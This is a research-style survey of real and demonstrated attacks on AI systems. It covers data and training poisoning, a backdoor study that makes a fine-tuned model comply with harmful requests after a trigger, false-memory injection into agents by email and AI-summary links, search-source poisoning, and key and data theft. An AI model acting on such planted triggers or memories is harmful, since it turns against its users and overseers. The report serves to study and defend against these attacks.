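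Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a deeper objection that would apply to such a model too. Suppose an email asks an agent to pay a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it, and the agent can't check whether this is true. Since the email is identical either way, the agent must pay with the same probability *q* whether the claim is true or false. It therefore carries out an attack with probability *q* and wrongly refuses a genuine request with probability 1 − *q*, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount.

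The argument's weak point is its assumption that the agent can't check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their proof does not establish that such indistinguishable cases always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. A human clerk with only the email would have the same problem, so companies have the clerk look up the approval. An agent with access to reliable approval records can do the same. The argument is therefore strongest against agents that must act alone on claims nobody has recorded.

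People who argue for containment assume that some attacks will get through. Willison (2026) accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but notes that 6,000 failed attempts in one public challenge don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. He advises against using an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage. In one test, strict data tracking blocked every attack even though the model was vulnerable, but the agent lost most of its usefulness.

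There is little public evidence of how well containment works outside tests. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, Constantin (2026) interviewed Mick McNeil, whose company sells banks a system that restricts agents' access and requires human approval for important steps. McNeil said that no vendor "can honestly promise to catch every injection". When asked what had triggered an approval or a stop in a customer's live system, he said the company does not discuss individual customers' operations.

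## Poisoned training data, search sources and memory

An agent that checks a claim against other records is safe only if those records are accurate, and attackers can try to corrupt them. Data poisoning can target the data a model learns from, the sources it looks up when it answers, or the notes an assistant keeps about its user. Spammers, propagandists and ordinary businesses have all tried data poisoning, though there is little evidence of how much they gained.

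### How long the damage lasts

Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses the model. Deleting a poisoned web page after training does not repair the model. The developer has to train the model further, or start again from an earlier version, and may not know which documents were poisoned.

A chatbot with web search fetches pages when someone asks a question and bases its answer on them, so a false page can mislead anyone who asks about its subject. The page does not change the model, so it can mislead people only until it disappears or the search tool stops returning it.

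Poisoned memory usually affects one person or company. Many assistants save notes, such as a user's job or preferred suppliers, and add them to the model's input in later conversations. A false note stays until someone deletes it, and few people read their assistant's notes.

Kiribuchi and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for training data and group poisoned sources with prompt injection. Poisoned sources and prompt injection do overlap, but a poisoned source can work without any instructions if it contains a false statement that looks like a fact.

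### Tay and the Gmail filter

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and was meant to learn from them. Users, some of them organised on the message board 4chan, got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness the company had overlooked. MITRE's ATLAS lists the case as "Tay Poisoning".

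That label doesn't fit much of what Tay posted. Many of the worst messages were sentences that users had told Tay to repeat, which it could do without learning anything. But users did not dictate everything. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, for example, Tay replied with a remark about Hitler. It may have learned this from hostile users, or from the public text that Microsoft had used to build it.

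Poisoning would be much more likely if there were evidence that Tay began insulting people who had not provoked it only after the attack began. Microsoft never published a technical account that settled the question. The attack on Tay is confirmed, but poisoning is only a possible explanation for part of it.

The attempts on Gmail's spam filter were more clearly poisoning. The filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported large numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Google had seen at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

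Suppose 10,000 real recipients mark a message as spam and a spammer marks it as legitimate from 40,000 fake accounts. A filter that gave every report equal weight would learn to classify the message as legitimate. Bursztein advised developers to limit how much of the training data a small group of users or internet addresses can supply. Google did not publish whether any of the four attempts changed what the filter blocked, so they count only as observed attempts.

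### The 250-document study

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data to poison it. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker did need a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. Because models learn from far more text than any spammer could write, the size of the training data seemed to offer some protection.

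In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a long run of random words.

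The researchers aimed to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. A poisoned model would write normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training the models. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably damaged text.

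With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, which totaled about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the training data, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

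The team also continued the training of another model, the openly available Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data.

In a more dangerous version, the researchers poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. The researchers needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. They got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

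### From test models to products

These are all laboratory results, and they do not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a deployed chatbot. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to publish them, wait for a developer to collect them and hope they got through the developer's filters, which might well remove pages of random words. Anthropic considers access to the training data a bigger obstacle than the number of documents. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

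However, access may not be very difficult to get. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical training collection. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the largest model in their study.

The backdoor would also have to survive the rest of the model's training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would survive realistic safety training, and they accept that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. When they kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Earlier studies of how long backdoors last are inconclusive.

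Leading commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code. The study is good evidence that more training data does not automatically dilute an attack, but it can't show how many documents would be enough to poison a current product.

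Poisoning may be a more immediate risk for companies that fine-tune models on their own data, because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller and outside contractors often supply some of the material. But few practitioners in a survey by Grosse and colleagues had training data that outsiders could access, so an attacker would often need help from an employee or a contractor.

### A false claim in a day

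Planting a false claim in a chatbot's sources is much easier, because it may take only one web page. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that did not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Claude was not.

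Germain's demonstration used live products but an easy subject. Nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology reporters, so the search tools had no better page to find. A false claim about a well-known person's date of birth would have had to compete with thousands of accurate pages.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to do this for political purposes is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites carry no original content and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

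The sites seem to have few readers. DW reports that some have about 1,000 visitors a month, while the Russian state broadcaster RT has more than 14.4 million. Many analysts conclude that the articles are meant for chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading their narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but doesn't prove that anyone built the network for that purpose. Russian propagandists also have an incentive to produce impressive numbers to justify their budgets.

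Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Their audit tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, the auditors asked about each claim three times, once as an innocent user, once with a leading question and once as someone with bad intentions. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked directly to false stories on Pravda sites.

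Other audits have since used different questions and reached very different results. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots the same 13 questions eight times each. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos tested five models in July 2026 on claims from a different source, an EU-sanctioned foundation created by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), an October report commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, covers two models and topics that mainstream media had barely reported.

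| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers | Share that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from Pravda sites | 450 | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, most of them obscure | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims from the sanctioned foundation | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage | 256 | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 71% (Mistral Large) |

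These figures can't be used to tell whether chatbots are getting better or worse, because the questions and scoring changed each time. GDI counted contested claims as well as false ones. Another NewsGuard audit, *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), found that chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, but that figure includes cases where they gave no answer. The apparent fall from 33% may therefore not reflect any improvement.

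### Whether the chatbots were manipulated

Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is scarce. In their test, 34 answers (8%) cited the network. All 34 answered narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, and none answered the three questions about widely debunked claims. Only four of the 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

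They also criticise NewsGuard's audit for withholding its full list of questions, using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. These are serious objections to the 33% figure, but their own 5% comes from only 13 questions asked on a single day, and another 13 might have produced a quite different rate.

A larger study supports their view that the danger to ordinary users is modest. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially in response to general questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that did present the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it. Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher earlier estimates mainly to small samples. GDI's 70% is compatible with these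 findings because it measures what happens in the gaps, not how often people ask about them.

The data-void explanation doesn't rule out manipulation, though. Lawfare describes how propagandists exploit such voids by spreading a story across fringe websites until AI systems pick it up. Anyone who invents an event also creates a void, since reputable outlets have no reason to cover something that did not happen. Chatbots use bad sources when good ones are scarce, and a network that publishes thousands of articles a day makes it more likely that a bad source is available.

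The objection applies more strongly to the claim that Russia has already corrupted the models' training. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article has probably just found it through a search. Its operator could prevent this by excluding the network's sites from searches, and GDI suggests keeping a regularly updated list of them. Such a list would miss claims that had moved to more respectable pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites, so the material can also reach search results, and possibly training data, through Wikipedia.

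Chatbots have repeated the network's claims, so this is a confirmed attack if the network's operators meant to influence chatbots. They plausibly did, but the public evidence of that intent is mostly indirect.

### Companies that planted favourable notes

Businesses have tried to add favourable notes about themselves to AI assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were putting AI-summary buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and save a note that the company was a trustworthy source.

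Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different examples in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses in 14 industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free tools for adding such buttons were available online, and their makers advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These requests arrived as if the user had typed them, unlike hidden promotional text on a web page, so separating trusted from untrusted content would not stop them, just as it would not have stopped the Nx malware. The assistant would have to treat any request from a link with suspicion, or ask the user before saving anything from it.

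Microsoft observed real attempts but did not publish how many people clicked or how many notes the assistants saved. The results varied between assistants and over time, and some methods had stopped working on Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft's examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted recommendation, are hypothetical.

The 50 examples were different wordings, each of which could have reached thousands of people or nobody. The search also covered only links in email, so it would have missed buttons that people found while browsing. Most assistants let users view and delete saved notes, so users can repair the damage themselves, but they first have to suspect that something is wrong.

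### False memories by email

In July 2026 two research teams published laboratory attacks that didn't require the user to click anything. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent an agent a single email intended to plant a false memory. They counted the attack as successful only if the agent saved the false information, didn't tell the user and acted on it in a new session.

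The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) against OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker could not see how the target responded or send a second email, but had practised on a similar agent. Such agents can check email on a schedule, when their users aren't watching.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email which claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. In tests on five agent designs and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted information, and it affected their later behaviour about 60% of the time. The 60% figure is a better measure of the danger, because many agents save nearly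 everything they read.

Torres and colleagues also tested a defence that restricts what an agent may save and screens each memory before the agent uses it. The defence greatly reduced the attack's success with little loss of usefulness to the agent. But they designed it with their own attack in mind, so it might do worse against an attacker who had studied it. Zhang and colleagues' emails remained effective against several existing defences.

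Planted text can also move from one agent to another. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) covers an experiment by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL in which such text spread through files that agents keep between sessions. A one-paragraph warning almost stopped the spread.

A warning is less likely to help against a false address, which looks exactly like a real one. The agent would need to record where it learned the address and ask the user to confirm it before sending anything confidential there.

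## Theft of model access, capabilities and data

Thieves can get much more by directly attacking the accounts, models and databases of AI companies and their customers than by planting a false address in an agent's memory to divert one person's messages. They have stolen paid access and business records, and American companies and agencies accuse Chinese competitors of copying models' abilities on a large scale. As of early December 2026, no theft of the weights of a leading closed model, whose developer keeps them private, appears to be public.

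### What a thief can take

AI companies bill customers for all use of their access keys, so someone who steals a key can run up charges until somebody notices. The security firm Sysdig estimated in May 2024 that a victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day if the thief used the key heavily and constantly.

A rival that trains on a model's answers saves research time and computing power, but it gets only an imitation and still needs a capable model of its own to train. Someone who steals the weights has the original and can retrain it in private to remove its safety rules. Running a leading model takes many expensive chips, so its weights would be most useful to a state or a large company.

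AI services also hold their users' data. People tell chatbots about their health, legal problems and work, and companies connect chatbots to customer records. The credentials for those connections can be more valuable to an attacker than the conversations, because they give access to other systems.

### The Storm-2139 case

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of breaking into its Azure OpenAI Service, through which companies rent OpenAI's models. Two months later Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, used customers' credentials it had found exposed in public sources. The *Storm-2139* entry in Malpedia, a German malware reference, says the group resold access and used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to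 make intimate images of people without their consent.

Buyers could use someone else's account and get around the safety rules. All the activity appeared under a legitimate customer's name, so that customer would be billed for it and suspected first. In its court filing, Microsoft (2025) asks for damages and bases part of its case on federal racketeering law. Its claims about the four defendants are allegations, not court findings. But the misuse itself counts as a confirmed attack because it took place on servers that Microsoft could inspect.

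Criminals also steal keys through malware, including the tampered Nx and LiteLLM packages, and some use the keys to attack other organisations. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacker with a political cause who used stolen keys in a campaign against several victims. A stolen key lets an attacker work without opening an account, so the provider has less to trace.

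### Hijacked computing clusters

Attackers can also take over the computers that run AI models. Many organisations use Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. Ray's developers designed it for closed networks, so it accepted jobs without a login. Some operators connected their clusters to the internet anyway, and attackers submitted their own jobs to them.

De Yeager, in *ShadowRay 2.0*, dates the first wave of these attacks to between September 2023 and March 2024. MITRE ATT&CK, the counterpart of ATLAS for conventional hacking, records that the attackers stole computing power and exposed sensitive data. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported a second campaign, in which the attackers used hijacked clusters to mine cryptocurrency and to spread the attack to other clusters.

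Both waves are confirmed attacks. The attackers did not have to deceive a model to take over a machine that lacked a login, although Lumelsky and Elbaz of the security firm Oligo present the later wave as AI attacking AI. Ray's developers dispute that the missing login is a flaw and had left it unpatched by design. Operators who waited for a patch therefore remained exposed, but they could have protected themselves by keeping their clusters off the public internet.

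### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions or tasks, saves the answers and trains another model to reproduce them. The stronger model is called the teacher and the other the student. Suppose the teacher answers question x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. Training adjusts the student's weights to increase

log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

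where P is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer. If the student gave the teacher's next word a 10% chance before training and a 60% chance afterwards, it has become more likely to write that word itself. Over many varied answers, it can also learn habits that help with new questions.

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described a more efficient version in 2015, in which the student also learns from the probability the teacher assigned to each alternative. Commercial services reveal few of these probabilities, so outsiders train their students mostly on text. Written-out reasoning is especially useful because it shows the student how to reach an answer. A teacher can also grade the student's attempts, which lets the student improve with practice and perhaps surpass the teacher at some tasks.

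AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, notes that the technique is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. Distillation counts as an attack here when the developer has to deceive the model's owner to get the model's answers.

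### The companies' accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounted for less than 1% of the total. Some of its requests were for Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers.

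Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. While MiniMax's campaign was under way, Anthropic saw nearly half of its traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

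Other companies made similar accusations that month. Lawfare reports that Google cited an attack with 100,000 queries to Gemini. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's staff had found ways to disguise where their requests came from, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many requests there were.

Anthropic later reported much higher figures. In June it wrote to US senators about operators linked to Alibaba, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). In September it described five campaigns and again attributed the largest to Alibaba. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) gives the total, and Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the details for Alibaba.

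| Anthropic's disclosure | Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June 2026, for 22 April to 5 June | Operators linked to Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | About 25,000 |
| September 2026, Alibaba only, for May to July | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| September 2026, all five campaigns | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and others | Nearly 200 million | No total |

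These counts can't be added together, because the June and September periods overlap. They also don't show that distillation grew twelvefold between February and September, because the disclosures cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

Some exchanges may also have had a purpose other than training. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used its replies as training data. If so, the same exchange could both serve a customer and train a model. Some of these conversations contained sensitive information, and the customers may not have known it was going to another company.

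Anthropic could count the exchanges on its own service, so the unauthorised use is well established. It says it identified the companies responsible from technical traces and, for some accounts, details that matched particular employees, but this is harder to check because it has not published the underlying records. It also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, which it argues these findings justify.

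### The US advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In their joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The companies allegedly gained access through resellers, cloud providers, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports the allegation that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus by mid-2026.

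The advisory is unusually specific, but some of its details are inconsistent. It names 12 American models and says DeepSeek distilled them between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which came out in December 2024 and January 2025. At least eight of the 12 did not exist when DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have meant the updates, but one of the listed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes a small OpenAI model that anyone may download for free.

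The agencies also call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek's technical report, however, said that the figure covered the final training run but not earlier research and experiments.

China rejected the advisory the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson, who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

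The ministry is right that distillation is common, but this doesn't address the complaint about false accounts and broken terms of service. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese models, but those were open models that their makers had published for others to use. The charge of a double standard has more force about training data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of their books.

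### How much of China's progress it explains

An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure how much distillation contributed.

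The number of exchanges can support either view. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would contain 151 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 100 times as many, so even the largest campaign could have supplied only a small part of a training set that size. But a developer needs far fewer examples for the later training that teaches a model to reason or use tools. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one such stage for R1, so a company that chose its questions well could gain a lot from a few hundred thousand answers.

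Some copying may also be accidental. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in *Nature* in September 2025 that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages they had collected contained some. If a model sounds like Claude or ChatGPT, that is weak evidence that its developer secretly set out to copy them.

Seeing how fast Chinese models improve after losing access to American ones would be more informative. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said in April that abilities acquired by distillation may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Even that test would be hard to interpret, because the United States is also restricting China's access to chips.

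The September advisory recommends that AI companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a rival's training data without revealing that the company had noticed. But an innocent customer could also get bad answers without warning, so a false alarm would do more harm than wrongly blocking a request would.

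### Credentials stolen from a chat agent

The largest confirmed data theft through an AI product in 2025 involved Drift, a chat agent from the American company Salesloft. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many connected it to Salesforce, the service where they kept sales and support records. For each connection, Drift held a token that let it access the business's records without a password.

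An intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens. Between 8 and 18 August the intruder used them to copy records from Salesforce, and searched the copies for passwords and cloud keys. Google's researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Victims included the security companies Zscaler, Proofpoint and Palo Alto Networks.

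Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen material. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them. The identity company Okta escaped because its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses, so a stolen token would not work from anywhere else.

The Drift theft counts as an attack on a deployed AI system because the chat agent's permissions made it possible, even though the intruder did not have to manipulate the agent itself. It is much better established than the thefts that researchers fear from hidden instructions, since many victims checked their records and confirmed the loss. The figure of 700 includes organisations that the intruder could have accessed but that may not have lost anything.

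### DeepSeek and McDonald's

In January 2025 researchers at Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem.

That June the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined the Paradox.ai chatbot that McDonald's uses to screen job applicants. They guessed the very weak password of an old test account, and another flaw then let them open applicants' records. They could have opened as many as 64 million. Paradox said the pair had viewed five applicants' details and that no other outsider had used the account. It fixed the flaws within a day or so.

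Both cases are demonstrations, and there is no public evidence that a criminal took anything. The numbers count the records a thief could have reached, and one applicant may have had several. Paradox's statement about its test account is stronger evidence than what is known about DeepSeek, which has not fully disclosed who, if anyone, opened the database before Wiz did.

### Inside the laboratories

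An insider at an AI company can alter a model's behaviour as well as steal from the company. On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had bypassed the usual review and made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The company reversed the change, began publishing the instructions and promised to monitor Grok around the clock.

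If that explanation is accurate, this was an attack by an insider. xAI did not name the person, and outsiders have only the company's word that the change was unauthorised. Some critics doubted xAI's account because Elon Musk, who owns the company, had promoted similar claims about South Africa. The change affected Grok's written instructions, not its weights, so xAI could undo it within hours. Nothing suggests that anyone stole data.

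In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations.

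Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. The intruders were researchers, so the case is a demonstration, although it exposed real customer details. It shows that a determined outsider could reach part of Anthropic's office systems, but no route from there to the model weights has been made public.

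On 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's October article *OpenAI employee arrested*. The case is an alleged attempt to obtain confidential conversations, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. A recording of executives could be valuable to a competitor because it might reveal research plans or where something worth stealing is kept.

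### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights

The known leaks of model weights involved less closely guarded models. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, who could pass them on without breaking into any computer system.

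Researchers have also recovered a small part of a closed model's weights from the outputs of its public service. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. One layer is not enough to run a model. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make such extraction harder.

Other thefts from leading companies involved designs and plans. In 2024 US prosecutors charged the former Google engineer Linwei Ding with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. In early 2023 an intruder read OpenAI employees' discussions on an internal forum but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, and the public learned of the breach only from a newspaper report more than a year later.

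That delay is one reason the lack of a public case does not prove that no theft has occurred. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, and a state that had them would probably run them in secret. The files are very large, so a company can watch for unusual transfers, but it has little reason to announce one that it missed. Breach laws mainly protect personal data, which does not include weights. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report thefts of weights to the state only if they lead to death or injury.

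## Which attacks are likely to grow by about 2029

Forecasts of attacks on AI systems have usually been right about what is technically possible but much less reliable about what criminals will choose to do. The attacks most likely to grow by about 2029 are malicious add-ons for AI tools and fraud against agents that can spend money, because both are clearly profitable and have a growing number of targets. A single theft of a leading model or hijacking of a vehicle could do more harm, but there is less reason to expect many of these.

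### Altered road signs and planted text

In the summer of 2017, researchers posted the first version of the study in which stickers made a classifier misread a stop sign. News reports soon warned that vandals could crash driverless cars this way. More than nine years later, nobody seems to have publicly traced a crash to such an attack. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) reviews more than 70 publications from 2017 to 2025. It gives years and losses for four frauds that used cloned voices or faked video, but no dates, places or victims for its examples of attacks with altered images.

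As early as July 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues gave a good reason for scepticism: an alteration that fools a car's software in one view usually fails in others. Later tests from a moving car partly answered this objection. The bigger problem with the forecast was that attackers had little reason to alter signs this way. It is hard to make money from a misread sign, and someone who only wants to cause a crash can remove the sign.

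The prediction about planted text has proved more accurate. In February 2023 Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They expected attackers to use it for data theft and fraud, and thought planted instructions might copy themselves from one assistant to another. Researchers have since demonstrated much of this on live products, and Google measured a 32% rise in malicious instructions on the web over the winter of 2025–26. But outside coding agents, the only publicly known theft resembling what they predicted is the token transfer through Grok in May 2026.

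One reason for the delay is that a criminal who hijacked an assistant in 2023 gained little more than a strange answer. Agents that can act are far more valuable to hijack. But thieves gain no more from a misread road sign than they did in 2017, and having more driverless cars on the road doesn't change that.

### Estimating the loss

Four questions help to judge whether a possible attack will become a common one: how many systems are exposed, what an attacker gains, what an attempt costs, and how well the defences hold. The answers feed into a simple formula:

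expected loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose that agents that shop and pay for their users encounter planted text 20 million times in a year, that one attempt in 1,000 works, and that each success costs the victim $50. These assumed figures give 20,000 successful attacks and a total loss of $1 million.

Now suppose that by 2029 the number of attempts has grown twentyfold, to 400 million, and that agents can spend more, so the average loss is $200. Suppose also that defences have become ten times better, so only one attempt in 10,000 works. Then 40,000 attacks would succeed and the total loss would be $8 million, eight times as much as before. If the number of attempts had only doubled, the total loss would have fallen to $800,000. The result depends heavily on the number of attempts, which is the hardest figure to predict.

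The number of attempts is hard to predict partly because it depends on the other figures. A criminal has a reason to continue only while the success rate multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of an attempt. With a success rate of one in 1,000 and a gain of $50, each attempt must cost less than five cents. A scam page that thousands of agents visit could easily cost less than that per visit. An attack that costs $25 to prepare for one target would need a gain of more than $25,000 at the same success rate, so it is worthwhile only against an agent with access to a company's money or secrets.

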